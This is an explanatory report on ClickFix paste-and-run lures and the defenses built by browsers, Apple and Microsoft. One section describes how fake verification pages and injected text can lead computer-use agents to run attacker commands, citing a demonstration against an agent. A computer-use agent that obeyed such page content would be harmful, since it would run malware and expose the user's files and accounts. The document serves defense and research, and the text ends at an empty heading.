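# Defenses against paste-and-run lures for people and for computer-use agents

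## How paste-and-run lures work on people and on agents

A paste-and-run lure is a web page or message that persuades its target to copy a command and run it on their own computer. Most pose as a small chore, such as fixing an error or ticking a box to prove one is human. Security researchers call attacks that use these lures ClickFix. A verification lure is one that poses as a CAPTCHA or another identity or security check. The attack needs no flaw in the browser or the operating system, because it relies on the target's own permission to run commands on their machine.

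At first, paste-and-run lures targeted only people. Since late 2024, AI companies have offered computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. An agent that browses the web for someone sees the same pages that person would, and it can also paste text from them. Whether a defense protects both people and agents or only one of them depends on the details of the attack.

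### From the lure page to the download

People reach lure pages through phishing emails, malicious advertisements and legitimate websites that attackers have broken into, according to Microsoft's threat researchers, who first saw the technique in email campaigns between March and June 2024. One campaign that May sent tens of thousands of emails to organizations in the United States and Canada, each with a web page attached. The page showed a fake Word document, an error message and a button that offered a fix. Attackers have since come to prefer links over attachments, and have largely replaced the fake errors with imitations of Google's and Cloudflare's human-verification boxes.

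Some of the usual advice to users does not help much here. In June 2025 the same researchers saw a campaign that impersonated the US Social Security Administration. The emails came from a real domain that the attackers had compromised, and the link ran through a Google advertising address. Hovering over the link to check where it led, as security training recommends, would have revealed nothing useful. Pressing "play" on certain sites for pirated films could also open a scam page in a new tab. The advertising redirects behind those sites could send tens of thousands of visitors a day, perhaps hundreds of thousands, to scam pages that included ClickFix lures.

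When the target clicks the button or checkbox on the page, a script copies the command to the clipboard. Meanwhile, the page plays an animation of a check in progress, then displays instructions for opening a system tool and pasting. The target never selects any text and may not realize they have copied anything. Reading the command may not help, since attackers often obfuscate it. Some also add a phrase about verification so that the part a victim notices looks right.

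The target then pastes the command into an execution surface, which is any place where a pasted command can run. Attackers have favored the Windows Run dialog, a small box that opens with a keyboard shortcut and launches whatever the user enters. Microsoft's researchers think attackers rely on most people not knowing what the box is for. Early lures sent people to a terminal window instead, where a warning about multi-line pastes may have deterred some of them, and attackers have kept trying other surfaces since. The Run dialog accepts at most about 259 characters, which leaves little room for malware, so the command usually fetches something larger.

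The pasted command uses a tool that ships with the operating system. On Windows this is most often PowerShell, a scripting tool that administrators use every day. It downloads code from the attacker's server and often runs it in memory, without saving a program file. The malware Microsoft observes most often in these attacks is Lumma Stealer, which steals information from the machine. Other campaigns install remote-control tools, or loaders that bring in more malware later.

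Some chains are much longer. In a campaign that began with Portuguese organizations in 2025, the pasted command downloaded a script, which wrote a second script to disk and scheduled it to run later. The second script downloaded a third, which looked for antivirus software, sent details of the machine to the attackers and scheduled a restart. After the restart, a large library file was supposed to install Lampion, a program that steals banking information. The researchers never received Lampion because someone had disabled the line of code that downloads it.

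### Why download and signing checks miss it

Most protection against malicious downloads checks files as they arrive. Mail filters scan attachments, and browsers check the files they save. A lure page passes only text through the browser, and the text does nothing until someone runs it. The download then happens outside the browser, through a trusted tool acting for the logged-in user. MITRE's *User Execution* (2025), an entry in the nonprofit's public catalog of attack techniques, notes that getting users to run a command themselves may bypass email filtering, browser sandboxing and other protections against malicious downloaded files.

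App-signing checks fail for a related reason. They test whether a program carries a valid signature from a known publisher, and the program that starts here is PowerShell or another Windows component, which has one. The malicious part is the text after the program's name, which is unsigned. If the downloaded code then runs inside a legitimate process already in memory, there may never be a new program file to test.

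Security tools can still detect the attack. The Lampion chain wrote several scripts to disk, where antivirus software could scan them. Every command also starts a process, which endpoint detection (software that watches processes and command lines on a computer) can examine. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report (2025) describes the in-memory download as "often invisible to traditional security tools", which seems right, though it is not always invisible. Defenders can still act when the target copies, pastes or runs the command, but they cannot rely on inspecting a file as it arrives.

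### How common it is

Microsoft put the share of attacks that use ClickFix at 47% in its 2025 report and at 12.8% in November 2026, but the two percentages are shares of different things. Use of the technique had grown very quickly, so the lower figure should not be read as a decline.

The 47% comes from Defender Experts, a service in which Microsoft's analysts hunt for threats in customers' systems and notify the customer when they find one. The report sorted the attacks in those notifications by how the attacker first got in. ClickFix was the most common method, followed by phishing at 35%, password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts) at 10%, compromised websites and poisoned search results at 7%, and software vulnerabilities at 1%. The low share for vulnerabilities is a hint that the sample is selective. It includes only what analysts judged worth telling a customer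 about, in organizations that use the service, and other data from the same year could look quite different. The 47% covers roughly July 2024 to June 2025, judging by the reporting periods given in the next edition (Microsoft, 2026), and the surge in ClickFix began only in November 2024.

Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), a product announcement that draws on the newer report, gives the 12.8% as ClickFix's share of all intrusions that Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, observed between June 2025 and June 2026. This is a much wider base than the notifications, since the definition doesn't require an analyst to have written the case up. ClickFix could have made up 47% of the notifications and 12.8% of all observed intrusions in the same month, so the two figures don't show whether its share rose or fell.

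According to the same announcement, ClickFix volume grew 23-fold between December 2025 and May 2026. The chart beside that figure shows the number of unique devices that ran ClickFix attacks each week, not a share. If growth was steady, volume nearly doubled every month, and the 12.8% average for the year understates the share in spring 2026 unless other intrusions grew just as fast. However, the multiple depends heavily on which two months are compared, and December may have been a low point. Still, Microsoft (2026) also lists ClickFix-style social engineering among the newer report's main takeaways, as one of the ways attackers continue to get in through people.

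All of these numbers come from one company, which sells protection against the attack and can count only what its own products and analysts see. They give some indication of ClickFix's share of intrusions, but they can't be used to estimate how often a given lure succeeds, because they leave out everyone who looked at a lure and closed the tab.

### What changes when the target is an agent

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Software around the AI model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, along with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model chooses an action, such as a click or a line of typing. The software carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished or something stops it. Because the screenshot is a flat picture, a dialog box from the operating system and a drawing of one on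 a stranger's website arrive as the same kind of data, and the model has to use context to tell them apart.

An agent can run a command in two ways. It can use a terminal window as a person would, by opening the window, pasting or typing the command and pressing Enter. Any warning that appears along the way will be in the agent's next screenshot. Many developers also give their agents a direct shell tool, where the model writes the command as text and the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, without opening a window or using the clipboard. A defense that monitors the clipboard or the moment of pasting can therefore cover an agent that uses a terminal window, but not one that uses a shell tool.

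An attacker who takes control of an agent gains its access, so the potential harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a companion catalog of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, agents running on a user's machine often have broad permission to execute commands, open files and manage credentials. In a summary of the newer report for security managers, Microsoft (2026) states that more than 40% of the organizations in its data use AI browsers daily. The summary also links AI browsers to incidents involving 57 malware families, but it does not separate cases where an agent took the harmful step from cases where the user did.

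Prompt injection is the general name for turning an agent against its user with text or images that the agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. Agents are vulnerable to it because the language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as parts of one input. Developers can label the parts, but the model has to learn to treat each part according to its label, and it may fail to.

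The crudest prompt injection is an explicit instruction to ignore previous instructions and do something else. For example, a user might ask an agent to fetch a price list from a supplier's website that contains an instruction to drop the task and send the user's files to a stranger. A well-trained model or a separate filter could notice that this instruction conflicts with the user's request and that it is addressed to an AI system, which is unusual on a supplier's website.

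A verification lure on the same site is much harder to notice. It blocks the agent from the price list and falsely presents running the command as a required step in the task. It does not contradict the user or claim authority over the agent, so an agent that believes the step is required can run the command while still trying to do what the user asked.

An agent has to follow some instructions on web pages to get anything done, such as those in cookie notices and checkout steps, so it can't refuse them all. Even instructions to copy and paste a command can be legitimate. Software installation guides routinely contain them, and a user may well ask an agent to follow one. The agent therefore has to judge whether the user would want this command, from this page, to run for this task, which is harder than spotting an instruction that is out of place.

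*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, draws a similar distinction in its classification of web content built to exploit agents. It separates content injection, which exploits the gap between what people see on a page and what a machine parses, from semantic manipulation, which corrupts an agent's reasoning and its checks on that reasoning. A verification lure seems closer to semantic manipulation, because its instructions are in plain view and only the command is hidden. It still counts as prompt injection under the broad definition above, since the agent acts on a stranger's instructions, but a filter that looks only for orders addressed to an AI system could easily miss it.

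People and agents probably fall for these lures for different reasons. Microsoft attributes people's mistakes to unfamiliarity with the Run dialog, but that can hardly explain why a model that writes PowerShell scripts on request would fall for a lure. A message explaining what a terminal is might stop a person without telling an agent anything new.

### The two MITRE entries

MITRE has separate entries for attacks on people and on agents. The one for people is Malicious Copy and Paste (T1204.004) in ATT&CK, MITRE's main catalog of attack techniques. MITRE created it in March 2025 and lists Windows, macOS and Linux as affected. The groups it names include Kimsuky and MuddyWater, which security researchers tie to North Korea and Iran respectively, so the technique is not confined to ordinary criminals. The entry is slightly broader than paste-and-run, because it includes Kali365, a tool whose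 victims hand over access to an account by copying a sign-in code, without running any command.

MITRE added the entry for agents, AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), to ATLAS in November 2025. It covers deceptive web content that baits computer-use agents or AI browsers into actions such as clicking buttons or copying code. MITRE warns that an agent can end up executing malicious code on the user's operating system. It says these attacks exploit how the agent interprets interface elements, visual cues or "prompt-like language", and only the last of these resembles an open instruction to the AI.

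In May 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that agents follow such lures, using one built on Anthropic's Claude. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Clickbait* reproduces the exercise as its case study. ATLAS rates the technique "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", which it uses for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. The evidence for agents so far comes mostly from experiments, rather than from the many real intrusions that show the lures work on people.

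The catalogs also list far fewer defenses for agents than for people. The ATT&CK entry recommends restricting which programs and scripts can run, blocking malicious downloads on the network and limiting risky web content. PromptRiskDB, an outside copy of the ATLAS material, lists no defenses for the agent entry. MITRE's countermeasure catalog, D3FEND, matches defenses to attacks through the files, processes and other objects that an attack touches. Its page for the agent technique, *AI Agent Clickbait*, lists none of these objects yet and includes a request for contributions.

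## Stopping the command in the browser

Most paste-and-run lures are web pages, and a page has to get its command onto the clipboard before anyone can paste it, so the browser is the earliest place to stop the command itself. For years browsers limited when a page could copy text but did not check the text's content. Opera began checking it in July 2026 and Chrome in October, after at least two security companies had released browser tools that did something similar.

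### What a page needs before it can copy

Browsers give web pages a function that copies text to the clipboard. web.dev's *Unblocking clipboard access*, a guide for developers, lists support for it in Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari. Most uses are legitimate, such as the copy button next to a code sample. The page's author chooses the text, which doesn't have to match anything on the screen, so a lure can display one command and copy another.

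The rules are stricter for reading the clipboard than for writing to it. According to *Clipboard API*, in Mozilla's developer reference, a page can read the clipboard only if the user has interacted with the page recently, and in some cases the browser should also ask the user to confirm. Under the specification, a page should have permission to write, and browsers may also require a recent interaction. Stricter rules for reading make sense if the main worry is theft, since people copy passwords and bank details. From that point of view, a page that overwrites the clipboard looks like a nuisance at worst.

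A recent interaction is technically called transient user activation. A click, tap or key press starts a short period in which the page may do things that the browser would otherwise refuse. The requirement stops a page from replacing the clipboard of someone who is only reading, but it does not stop a verification lure. People expect to click a box to prove that they are human, and the browser treats a click on a fake box like any other click because it cannot detect what the user thought the click was for.

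Browsers could require more than a click to copy text, for example by asking the user to approve each copy. But this prompt would also appear at every legitimate copy button, and someone who believes they are passing a security check would probably approve it. The newer checks examine the text instead.

### How Opera and Chrome check the text

Opera introduced Paste Protect on July 2, 2026, in the Early Bird mode of its Opera One browser. As Benavides García (2026) explains in *Opera is the first browser to natively protect you from clipboard attacks*, the browser examines the text a page tries to copy. If it detects a likely threat, it blocks the copy, so the command never reaches the clipboard. A red icon appears in the address bar, and a pop-up recommends closing the site. According to CyberInsider, the user can open the pop-up to see at least the beginning of what the page tried to copy.

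A user who is sure about the text can still copy it by holding down a button labeled unsafe. CyberInsider says the hold lasts several seconds, which is long enough to prevent accidental copying. The user can also exempt the whole site from Opera's warnings. This will suit developers who copy scripts from the same documentation every day, but the exemption would still apply if attackers later broke into the site and put a lure there.

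Paste Protect runs entirely on the user's computer. Benavides García writes that it neither reads nor stores the clipboard's contents and sends no data elsewhere. The browser has to examine whatever a page tries to copy, so the promise not to read the clipboard presumably covers everything else on it. According to Opera (2026), the feature is on by default and includes a protection from 2021 that guards against a copied web address or bank account number being swapped for another.

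Google announced Chrome's check on October 20, 2026, in a post by Jasika Bawa, a product manager for the browser. The check works only in Enhanced Protection, an optional mode of Safe Browsing, which is Google's service for identifying dangerous sites and files. Google says it added the check because these attacks "completely sidestep" Chrome's existing download protections, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Chrome Adds ClickFix Warnings to Stop Users From Running Malicious Commands* (2026).

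Chrome's check has more steps than Opera's. According to *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026), when the user copies a suspicious command, Chrome removes personally identifiable information from it and sends the rest to Safe Browsing for analysis. If the analysis finds the command dangerous, Chrome displays a warning.

Chrome alone selects which copied texts are suspicious enough to send to the server, so the server never analyzes a malicious command that Chrome misses. If Chrome sends a harmless command, the user loses a little privacy but sees no warning unless the server also misclassifies it.

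Google announced two other changes to Enhanced Protection at the same time, and either could stop a lure before anyone copies anything. Chrome now shows a milder warning on sites that resemble known malicious ones but that Google is not sure about. Its only warning used to be a full-page red screen, which it now keeps for sites known to be dangerous. The other change uses a version of Google's Gemini model to read page text and estimate, among other things, which brand the page claims to represent and how likely it is to be a scam. Pogorelec lists the model's targets as tech support scams, fake antivirus pages and fake browser updates. Some of those pages could carry paste-and-run lures, but the list does not include fake CAPTCHAs.

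### Extensions and workplace tools

Eye Security, a European security company, released a free extension for Chrome and Edge in October 2025. Van den Berg (2025) describes in *ClickFix Block* how the company built it. The first version was a short script that replaced the browser's copying function with a modified one. Whenever a page tried to copy text, the modified function searched the text for suspicious words, such as the names of Windows tools that attackers often use. If it found one, it copied nothing and showed an alert. Some of the words came from the phrases about verification that attackers add to reassure victims.

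The team tried the script on an open-source imitation of a fake CAPTCHA, and it worked. They then turned it into an extension, attacked it themselves and almost immediately found ways to bypass it. They fixed these and released the extension inside the company, where one of their developers found another bypass, which they also fixed. Van den Berg calls the result a proof of concept and expects attackers to try to get around it.

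This test was small and run by the tool's developers, but it is informative. A few colleagues defeated a keyword filter more than once in what seems to have been a short time, and criminals have more to gain from doing so. The extension also has a stricter mode that stops pages from copying anything, so it doesn't need to recognize bad commands. This mode is off by default because it breaks legitimate copy buttons. In either mode, the extension ignores text that a user selects and copies by hand.

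Van den Berg warns that the keyword mode may also, in rare cases, interfere with legitimate sites whose copy buttons contain similar terms. A page of instructions for system administrators is a likely example, since legitimate commands use the same Windows tools. Users can exempt a site, as they can in Opera.

In December 2025, Push Security updated the browser tool it sells to companies so that it monitors copy events and blocks those that involve malicious scripts. Push Security (2025) says that the tool can tell such scripts from code that employees copy for work, for example from the code-hosting site GitHub, with "minimal false positives", but the announcement gives no figure. Open-source options include the extension ClickFix Blocker. *Block malicious commands before you ever paste* (ClickFix Blocker) says that the extension's detection works offline on Windows, macOS and Linux, and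 that it shares reports with a community only if the user agrees.

An extension of this kind needs access to every page a person visits. Van den Berg compares this with password managers, which have similar access. That is a lot of access to give a small tool from an unfamiliar publisher, and people who don't want to grant it may prefer a check built into the browser.

### What each design gives up

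A check on the user's computer keeps the text private and can finish before the text is copied. But attackers can install the same software and test their lures against it without revealing anything to the defender. With a server-side check, Google can change the analysis for everyone at once, and any suspicious command that attackers try out in Chrome may end up on Google's servers. A server can also run larger AI models. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) presented Chrome's earlier AI-based scam detection, which used a small version of Gemini on the user's device. The October 2026 update moved that work to a more powerful model on Google's servers, so Google evidently thought the gain in detection justified sending some page text off the device.

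Some people will object to sharing their clipboard data with Google. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, describes the new protection as both better and more intrusive, and Loupia (2026), in *Chrome détecte les arnaques ClickFix que des arnaqueurs vous font copier*, says users get it in exchange for sending Google more data. The clipboard is sensitive because people use it for passwords, private messages and work documents, usually without considering that a browser company might see what they copy.

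Google replies that Chrome sends only suspicious commands and first removes anything that identifies the user. This answers much of the objection, since a private message doesn't look like a PowerShell command. It is less reassuring for programmers and system administrators, whose commands can contain access keys or the names of internal servers. These are secret but not personal information, so a filter built to remove people's names and email addresses might leave them in.

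In the wording that The Hacker News quotes, Google also promises never to log or keep page content sent to Gemini, or to train models on it. For copied commands, however, the protection Google describes is the removal of personal details. An employer deciding whether to turn on Enhanced Protection should ask separately whether clipboard text is logged, kept or used for training.

Blocking and warning differ most when the user ignores the message. If Opera blocks a copy and the victim carries on, they will paste whatever was on the clipboard before, which is probably harmless. Google describes Chrome's feature as a warning, so it has to appear before the victim pastes, and the victim has to believe it over the page's instructions. A warning therefore protects less than a block, though it also does less damage when the software is wrong.

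The clipboard is the last point the browser controls before a malicious command runs, at least when the command is meant for another program. The victim still has to paste the command and press Enter, and software outside the browser, such as Microsoft Defender's clipboard monitor, can act at that stage. Pawel Kurzelewski, Opera's head of security, therefore overstates slightly when he calls the clipboard the last point before a malicious command runs, in a comment quoted in ITPro's *Opera browser thinks it has the solution to stopping ClickFix malware attacks*.

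Defaults probably matter as much as any of this, because the people most likely to fall for a lure seem unlikely to look for a security setting or install an extension. Paste Protect reaches them without any effort if they use a version of Opera that includes it. Enhanced Protection is opt-in, but *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* (Ackerman and Li, 2025) reported more than a billion users in February 2025. In a workplace, an administrator can make the choice for everyone. None of these checks will help with an agent that never uses the browser's clipboard.

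### Warnings shown and infections prevented

The makers of these checks have mostly described how they work and have published little about how well they work. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, points out that Google did not publish the thresholds for its new site warnings or estimate how many more warnings users will see. Push Security and Eye Security both say false alarms are uncommon but give no rate.

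The false-alarm rate matters because malicious copies are so rare. In *Attack Techniques*, on the blog text/plain, Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender but writes in a personal capacity, considers blocking copies from the browser or warning on every paste into a sensitive place. He objects that 99.99% of the time nothing bad is happening. That figure is surely a guess, but it allows a rough calculation. If one copied text in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that catches every malicious text but also flags 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 100 false alarms for every real attack. Users would soon learn to dismiss the warnings. To get down to one false alarm per attack, the filter could flag only about one harmless text in 10,000.

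Google says that Enhanced Protection users are ten times safer from phishing, social engineering and other scams than Standard Protection users. Pogorelec explains that this figure comes from comparing the average number of safety warnings that users of each mode see. As Hesse (2026) notes in *Google Chrome verbessert Schutz vor Phishing und Online-Betrug*, the comparison does not count attacks that Chrome actually prevented.

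The number of warnings shown could be far larger than the number of infections prevented. The count includes warnings on harmless pages, warnings that users click past, and warnings shown to people who were about to close the tab anyway. For example, one of two equal-sized groups might see 100 warnings in a month and the other 1,000. If 500 of the extra 900 warnings were on harmless pages, and only 20 of the remaining 400 would have led to an infection, the extra warnings prevented at most 20 infections. We can't work out from the warnings alone whether that made anyone ten times safer, because that depends on how many infections there would otherwise have been. Enhanced Protection users also chose the mode, and they may visit riskier or safer sites than other people.

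The new site warnings will make the comparison even harder to interpret. Google says the milder design lets it show more warnings. These will raise the average for Enhanced Protection users and make Enhanced Protection look even safer, even if every extra warning appears on a harmless page.

A better test would turn on the copied-command check for a random half of a large group and compare infections afterward. Google may be poorly placed to run it, because the infection happens outside Chrome. Microsoft sees infections, but its latest ClickFix figures end in June 2026, before either browser's check was announced, so it is too early to look for an effect in them.

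### A campaign that stays inside the browser

Opera's and Chrome's announcements are both about commands that run on the victim's computer. *ClickFix moves into the browser* (Gallagher, September 2026) describes a campaign in which victims instead paste JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, into the browser itself. Gallagher works at Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco.

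The bait is a supposedly leaked report of a nonexistent flaw in services that swap one cryptocurrency for another. It promises bigger payouts to anyone who exploits the flaw, so it appeals mostly to people hoping to steal a little money. The attackers spread it through Telegram, text-sharing sites and a cybercrime forum. In early versions, from October 2025, the victim pasted a snippet of code into Chrome's address bar. In the latest version, the victim pastes the code into Tampermonkey, a legitimate extension that runs a user's own scripts on websites, so it loads again each time they visit the targeted site.

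Once it is running, the code changes the exchange's website as the victim sees it, replacing the cryptocurrency deposit addresses with the attackers' own and displaying fake bonuses to support their story. The attackers now store all the parts of the campaign in Google Docs and Google Sheets. The code fetches them from there, so the traffic is between an ordinary browser and Google.

A filter that looks for the names of Windows tools would find nothing here. Opera and Google could extend their checks to dangerous JavaScript, and may already do so to some extent, but this is harder because web developers routinely copy JavaScript and Tampermonkey exists to run scripts that alter web pages. Eye Security wrote the first version of its own defense as a Tampermonkey script. How victims copy the code may also matter, because Eye Security's extension does not examine text that someone selects and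 copies by hand, as they might from a shared document.

Opera's older protection against swapped account numbers might not help either. It detects changes to text the user has already copied. The Talos campaign does alter the clipboard, but it also changes the deposit address in the data the website sends, before the page displays it. If a victim copies that wrong address and pastes it unchanged, this kind of check would find no change.

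More than a decade ago, scammers gained access to people's Facebook accounts by persuading them to paste JavaScript into the address bar. According to Lawrence, browsers responded by removing the part of the pasted text that makes it run as a script. Chrome and Firefox now also block pasting into their developer tools by default. These defenses act where the code would run, so they don't depend on recognizing malicious code. But each place needs its own defense, and these didn't cover Tampermonkey. An employer can close that gap by blocking the extension on work computers.

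The campaign is narrow so far, and Gallagher does not consider it a specific threat to most organizations, but he warns that attackers could use the same methods against online shops and other websites that serve customers. It began before Opera and Chrome introduced their checks, so it is not evidence that those checks caused attackers to change their methods. In December 2025, Push Security reported another browser-only attack, which it named ConsentFix. The victim copies and pastes something that gives the attacker control of an online account. Victims who are already logged in don't need to enter a password. Passkeys, which resist ordinary phishing, do not prevent the attack.

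## Warning or blocking at the moment of pasting

Once a command is on the clipboard, the next chance to stop it is when the user pastes it somewhere that can run it. Software that checks at this point doesn't depend on the browser, so it can also catch commands that arrive by email or chat. An independent developer released a paste warning for the Mac in February 2026, and Apple built one into macOS the following month. On Windows, a Defender feature that Microsoft announced in November acts slightly earlier, clearing a malicious command from the clipboard before the user can paste it.

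### BlockBlock

BlockBlock is a free, open-source Mac security tool from the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation. Its developer, Patrick Wardle, added an optional paste warning after researchers found lures in Google's sponsored search results, including one that more than 15,000 people had already seen.

As Wardle (2026) explains in *ClickFix*, BlockBlock watches for the keyboard shortcut that pastes text. When someone presses it, BlockBlock checks whether the active program is one of several terminals on its list, including Apple's Terminal. If it is, BlockBlock freezes the terminal, displays the clipboard's contents and asks the user whether to allow the paste. If the user refuses, BlockBlock blocks the paste and empties the clipboard.

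The warning appears regardless of what the text says or where it came from. Wardle considered limiting it to text copied from browsers, but some lures arrive in other ways. In a case Google's Mandiant team reported that month, North Korean attackers invited people to a video meeting with a fake chief executive, who claimed their audio was faulty and gave them troubleshooting commands to run.

Wardle acknowledges that the tool recognizes only the keyboard shortcut for pasting, so it misses text pasted in any other way. He accepted this because most known lures tell victims to use the shortcut. He also notes that the tool needs the Mac's Accessibility permission to see key presses in other programs, and that users can dismiss the alert.

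The alternatives looked worse. On macOS, outside developers could not intercept a paste or get reliable notice that the clipboard had changed. A tool could keep checking the clipboard, but this would slow the computer and raise privacy concerns. It could also examine the process that the pasted command starts, as endpoint detection does. But a terminal runs pasted text line by line and handles some instructions without starting a process, so part of the command may have run before there is a process to examine.

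A warning on every paste would soon annoy someone who works in a terminal all day. BlockBlock reduces the annoyance by letting the user approve one paste and then allowing later ones in the same terminal. Wardle mainly intends the feature for people who rarely or never use a terminal, and who will therefore see few false alarms.

In late March, Wardle reported that BlockBlock had detected Infiniti Stealer, a newly discovered piece of Mac malware. BlockBlock didn't have to recognize the malware to do this, because it warns about every keyboard paste into a terminal. Wardle gives no figures on what victims do when they see the alert.

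### Apple's three protections

Apple released macOS 26.4 on March 24, 2026, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac*. The release included three independent protections against malicious commands and scripts. *Terminal and script protections*, in Apple's platform security guide, explains each one.

Terminal paste protection is a paste warning. When a user pastes text into Apple's Terminal, a dialog explains the risk, and the text does not run unless the user confirms. Like BlockBlock's warning, it ignores what the text says, but it appears only when all of these conditions hold:

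- The user has not opened Terminal in more than 30 days.
- macOS finds no common developer tools on the computer, such as Apple's Xcode or similar programs from other companies.
- The text comes from one of a set of apps that attackers often use to reach people, including popular web browsers, Messages, Mail, Preview and common third-party messaging apps.
- More than 24 hours have passed since the initial setup of the Mac. This grace period lets people configure a new computer in peace, and software updates do not restart it.

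In *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, Adam Codega describes security researcher Ferdous Saljooki's findings about how the warning works. The list of source apps had 74 entries, and more than 30 developer programs could turn the warning off. Saljooki also found that clicking "Paste Anyway" once disables the warning permanently, which Apple's guide doesn't mention. Clicking "Don't Paste" keeps it, but by then the user has opened Terminal, which restarts the 30-day count, so people who heed the warning seem to go without it for the next month. These findings are from the first weeks after the release, and Apple may have changed the details since.

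The second protection, pasteboard command blocking, covers every terminal program, including third-party ones, and has no exemption for experienced users. After a paste, XProtect, the antivirus software built into macOS, follows the processes that the command starts. It checks the internet addresses they contact against Apple's Safe Browsing service and blocks the process if it finds a known malicious source. It can also block behavior that matches known malware techniques. The command has therefore already started running when XProtect checks it, although the alert is titled "Malware Detected, Paste Blocked".

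The third protection, AppleScript scanning, covers scripts written in Apple's language for automating other programs or in its JavaScript equivalent. XProtect inspects every such script that runs, whether from a file or directly from memory, and blocks any that match the signature of known malware.

Early accounts of macOS 26.4 disagreed about whether Apple examines pasted commands. Codega wrote that it does not, while Jamf, which sells management and security software for Macs, wrote that it does. Codega's account fits the paste warning, and Jamf's is closer to pasteboard command blocking. In *No Paste for You!*, Wardle (2026) reverse-engineered XProtect and found that macOS notifies it of pastes and sends it the source app, the destination and the full text.

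BlockBlock could have used this kind of notice. Wardle showed, on a test machine with some of Apple's safeguards switched off, that an outside tool can receive the notice and see every paste. On an ordinary Mac, Apple reserves the notice for its own software, so BlockBlock still has to watch the keyboard. Apple may have good reasons to keep the contents of every paste from other companies' programs, but the restriction leaves Mac users who want a broader warning than Apple's with a less reliable one.

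### A novice and a developer

Suppose a novice and a developer find the same lure in Safari, copy its command and paste it into Terminal. The novice has owned a Mac for a year, has never opened Terminal and has no developer tools. The developer has Xcode and used Terminal this morning. The override column draws on Apple's security guide and on *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, an Apple support page for people who see one of the alerts.

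| Alert | Novice | Developer | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possible malware, Paste blocked" | Appears before anything runs | Does not appear | "Paste Anyway" button |
| "Malware Detected, Paste Blocked" | Appears if the novice pastes anyway and XProtect recognizes the source or behavior | Appears if XProtect recognizes the source or behavior | No button, but the user can report an error |
| "Malicious Script Blocked" | Appears if the attack runs an AppleScript that matches known malware | Same as for the novice | No button. For a script saved as a file, the user can override the block in Finder |

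The two malware alerts have no "Paste Anyway" button, as MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* also notes, and this makes them much stronger than the paste warning. A script that runs from memory has no file to approve in Finder, so the user would have to save it first and then ask for an override. Few people are likely to do that by accident.

If the attacker uses a new web address and new malware, the novice still gets the paste warning, but the developer may see nothing. *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026), a collection of reactions to the release, quotes the pseudonymous blogger Dr. Drang on a harmless test. Dr. Drang copied a command from Safari that downloaded a file and ran it, deleting a folder created for the test. No alert appeared, and Dr. Drang wondered whether there was any protection at all. Apple designed the feature to behave this way for experienced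 users when the source is not known to be malicious, which is also the case for the first victims of a new campaign.

In Tom's Guide's *I put Apple's new macOS ClickFix warnings to the test*, a reporter did get the warning immediately after pasting a harmless string that looked suspicious. Codega's account suggests that any other text from the browser would also have triggered it.

Exempting regular Terminal users spares them many false alarms, and it makes sense if experience protects people from these lures. But Apple's conditions are a rough measure of experience. A student who installed a code editor for one course counts as a developer, and someone who pasted in a printer fix two weeks ago counts as a Terminal user.

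People like the second may be becoming more common. Howard Oakley, who writes The Eclectic Light Company's site, argues that search engines and AI assistants have accustomed ordinary Mac users to pasting commands they do not understand, because commands are easier for these services to provide than directions through menus. If Oakley is right, the 30-day rule will exempt a growing share of the people Apple wants to protect. Oakley complains that Apple and other companies keep building technical workarounds for this habit while nobody tries to change it.

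### Clearing the clipboard on Windows

A paste warning for Windows would have to cover many places. Microsoft lists terminals, the Run dialog, File Explorer and the windows for opening and saving files among the places attackers have used to run commands. Defender's new clipboard monitor avoids this problem by acting between the copy and the paste. It looks for malicious commands copied from web content and clears any it detects from the clipboard, so the victim can't paste them anywhere. In organizations that have deployed Defender, the security team can see the detection and investigate what else happened on the computer.

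Microsoft is still rolling out the clearing step to all devices that run Defender Antivirus, so some computers may not have it yet. Microsoft plans to finish by the end of 2026.

For the victim, this works much like Opera's block on copying, but it doesn't require a particular browser. It is also close to the design Wardle rejected for the Mac, where outside developers get no reliable notice of clipboard changes. Microsoft may have had an easier time because it makes both Windows and Defender.

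Unlike Apple's paste warning, the clipboard monitor doesn't appear to exempt experienced users, and it doesn't ask victims to make a decision. But it has to recognize the command as malicious, and if it fails, the user gets no warning from it. A Mac novice gets Apple's warning even for a command that no security company has seen before. Microsoft has not published how many malicious commands the monitor catches or how many harmless ones it removes from the clipboard by mistake.

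Windows Terminal already had paste warnings. According to Microsoft's *Interaction settings in Windows Terminal*, the program displays one dialog when a user pastes more than one line and another when the text exceeds 5 KiB, roughly 5,000 plain characters. Both are on by default, and users can turn them off. The size warning exists mainly to keep an accidental paste from freezing the terminal. The multi-line warning has more to do with security, because in most command-line programs a line break works like pressing Enter, and pasted commands can run before the user has read them.

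The multi-line warning is only a rough guide to danger. It appears when a developer pastes routine multi-line code from a trusted source, but not when someone pastes a malicious single-line command. It also doesn't protect someone who pastes into the Run dialog. The Tom's Guide reporter preferred Apple's version because it takes the source of the text into account. In February 2025, Microsoft added controls for Windows Terminal's warnings to the settings screen of a preview version (Microsoft, 2025). This is more convenient than editing a configuration file, as users previously had to do, but it also makes the warnings easier to turn off for anyone who finds them irritating.

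Attackers still target terminals. Microsoft's *TerminalFix campaign deploys reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion* (2026) describes lures from August that directed people to Windows Terminal or PowerShell. Once pasted, the command printed colored status messages that imitated a Cloudflare check while it downloaded and launched malware. We don't know how many people saw a paste warning and stopped, so we can't say how much the warning helped.

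### The Script Editor campaign

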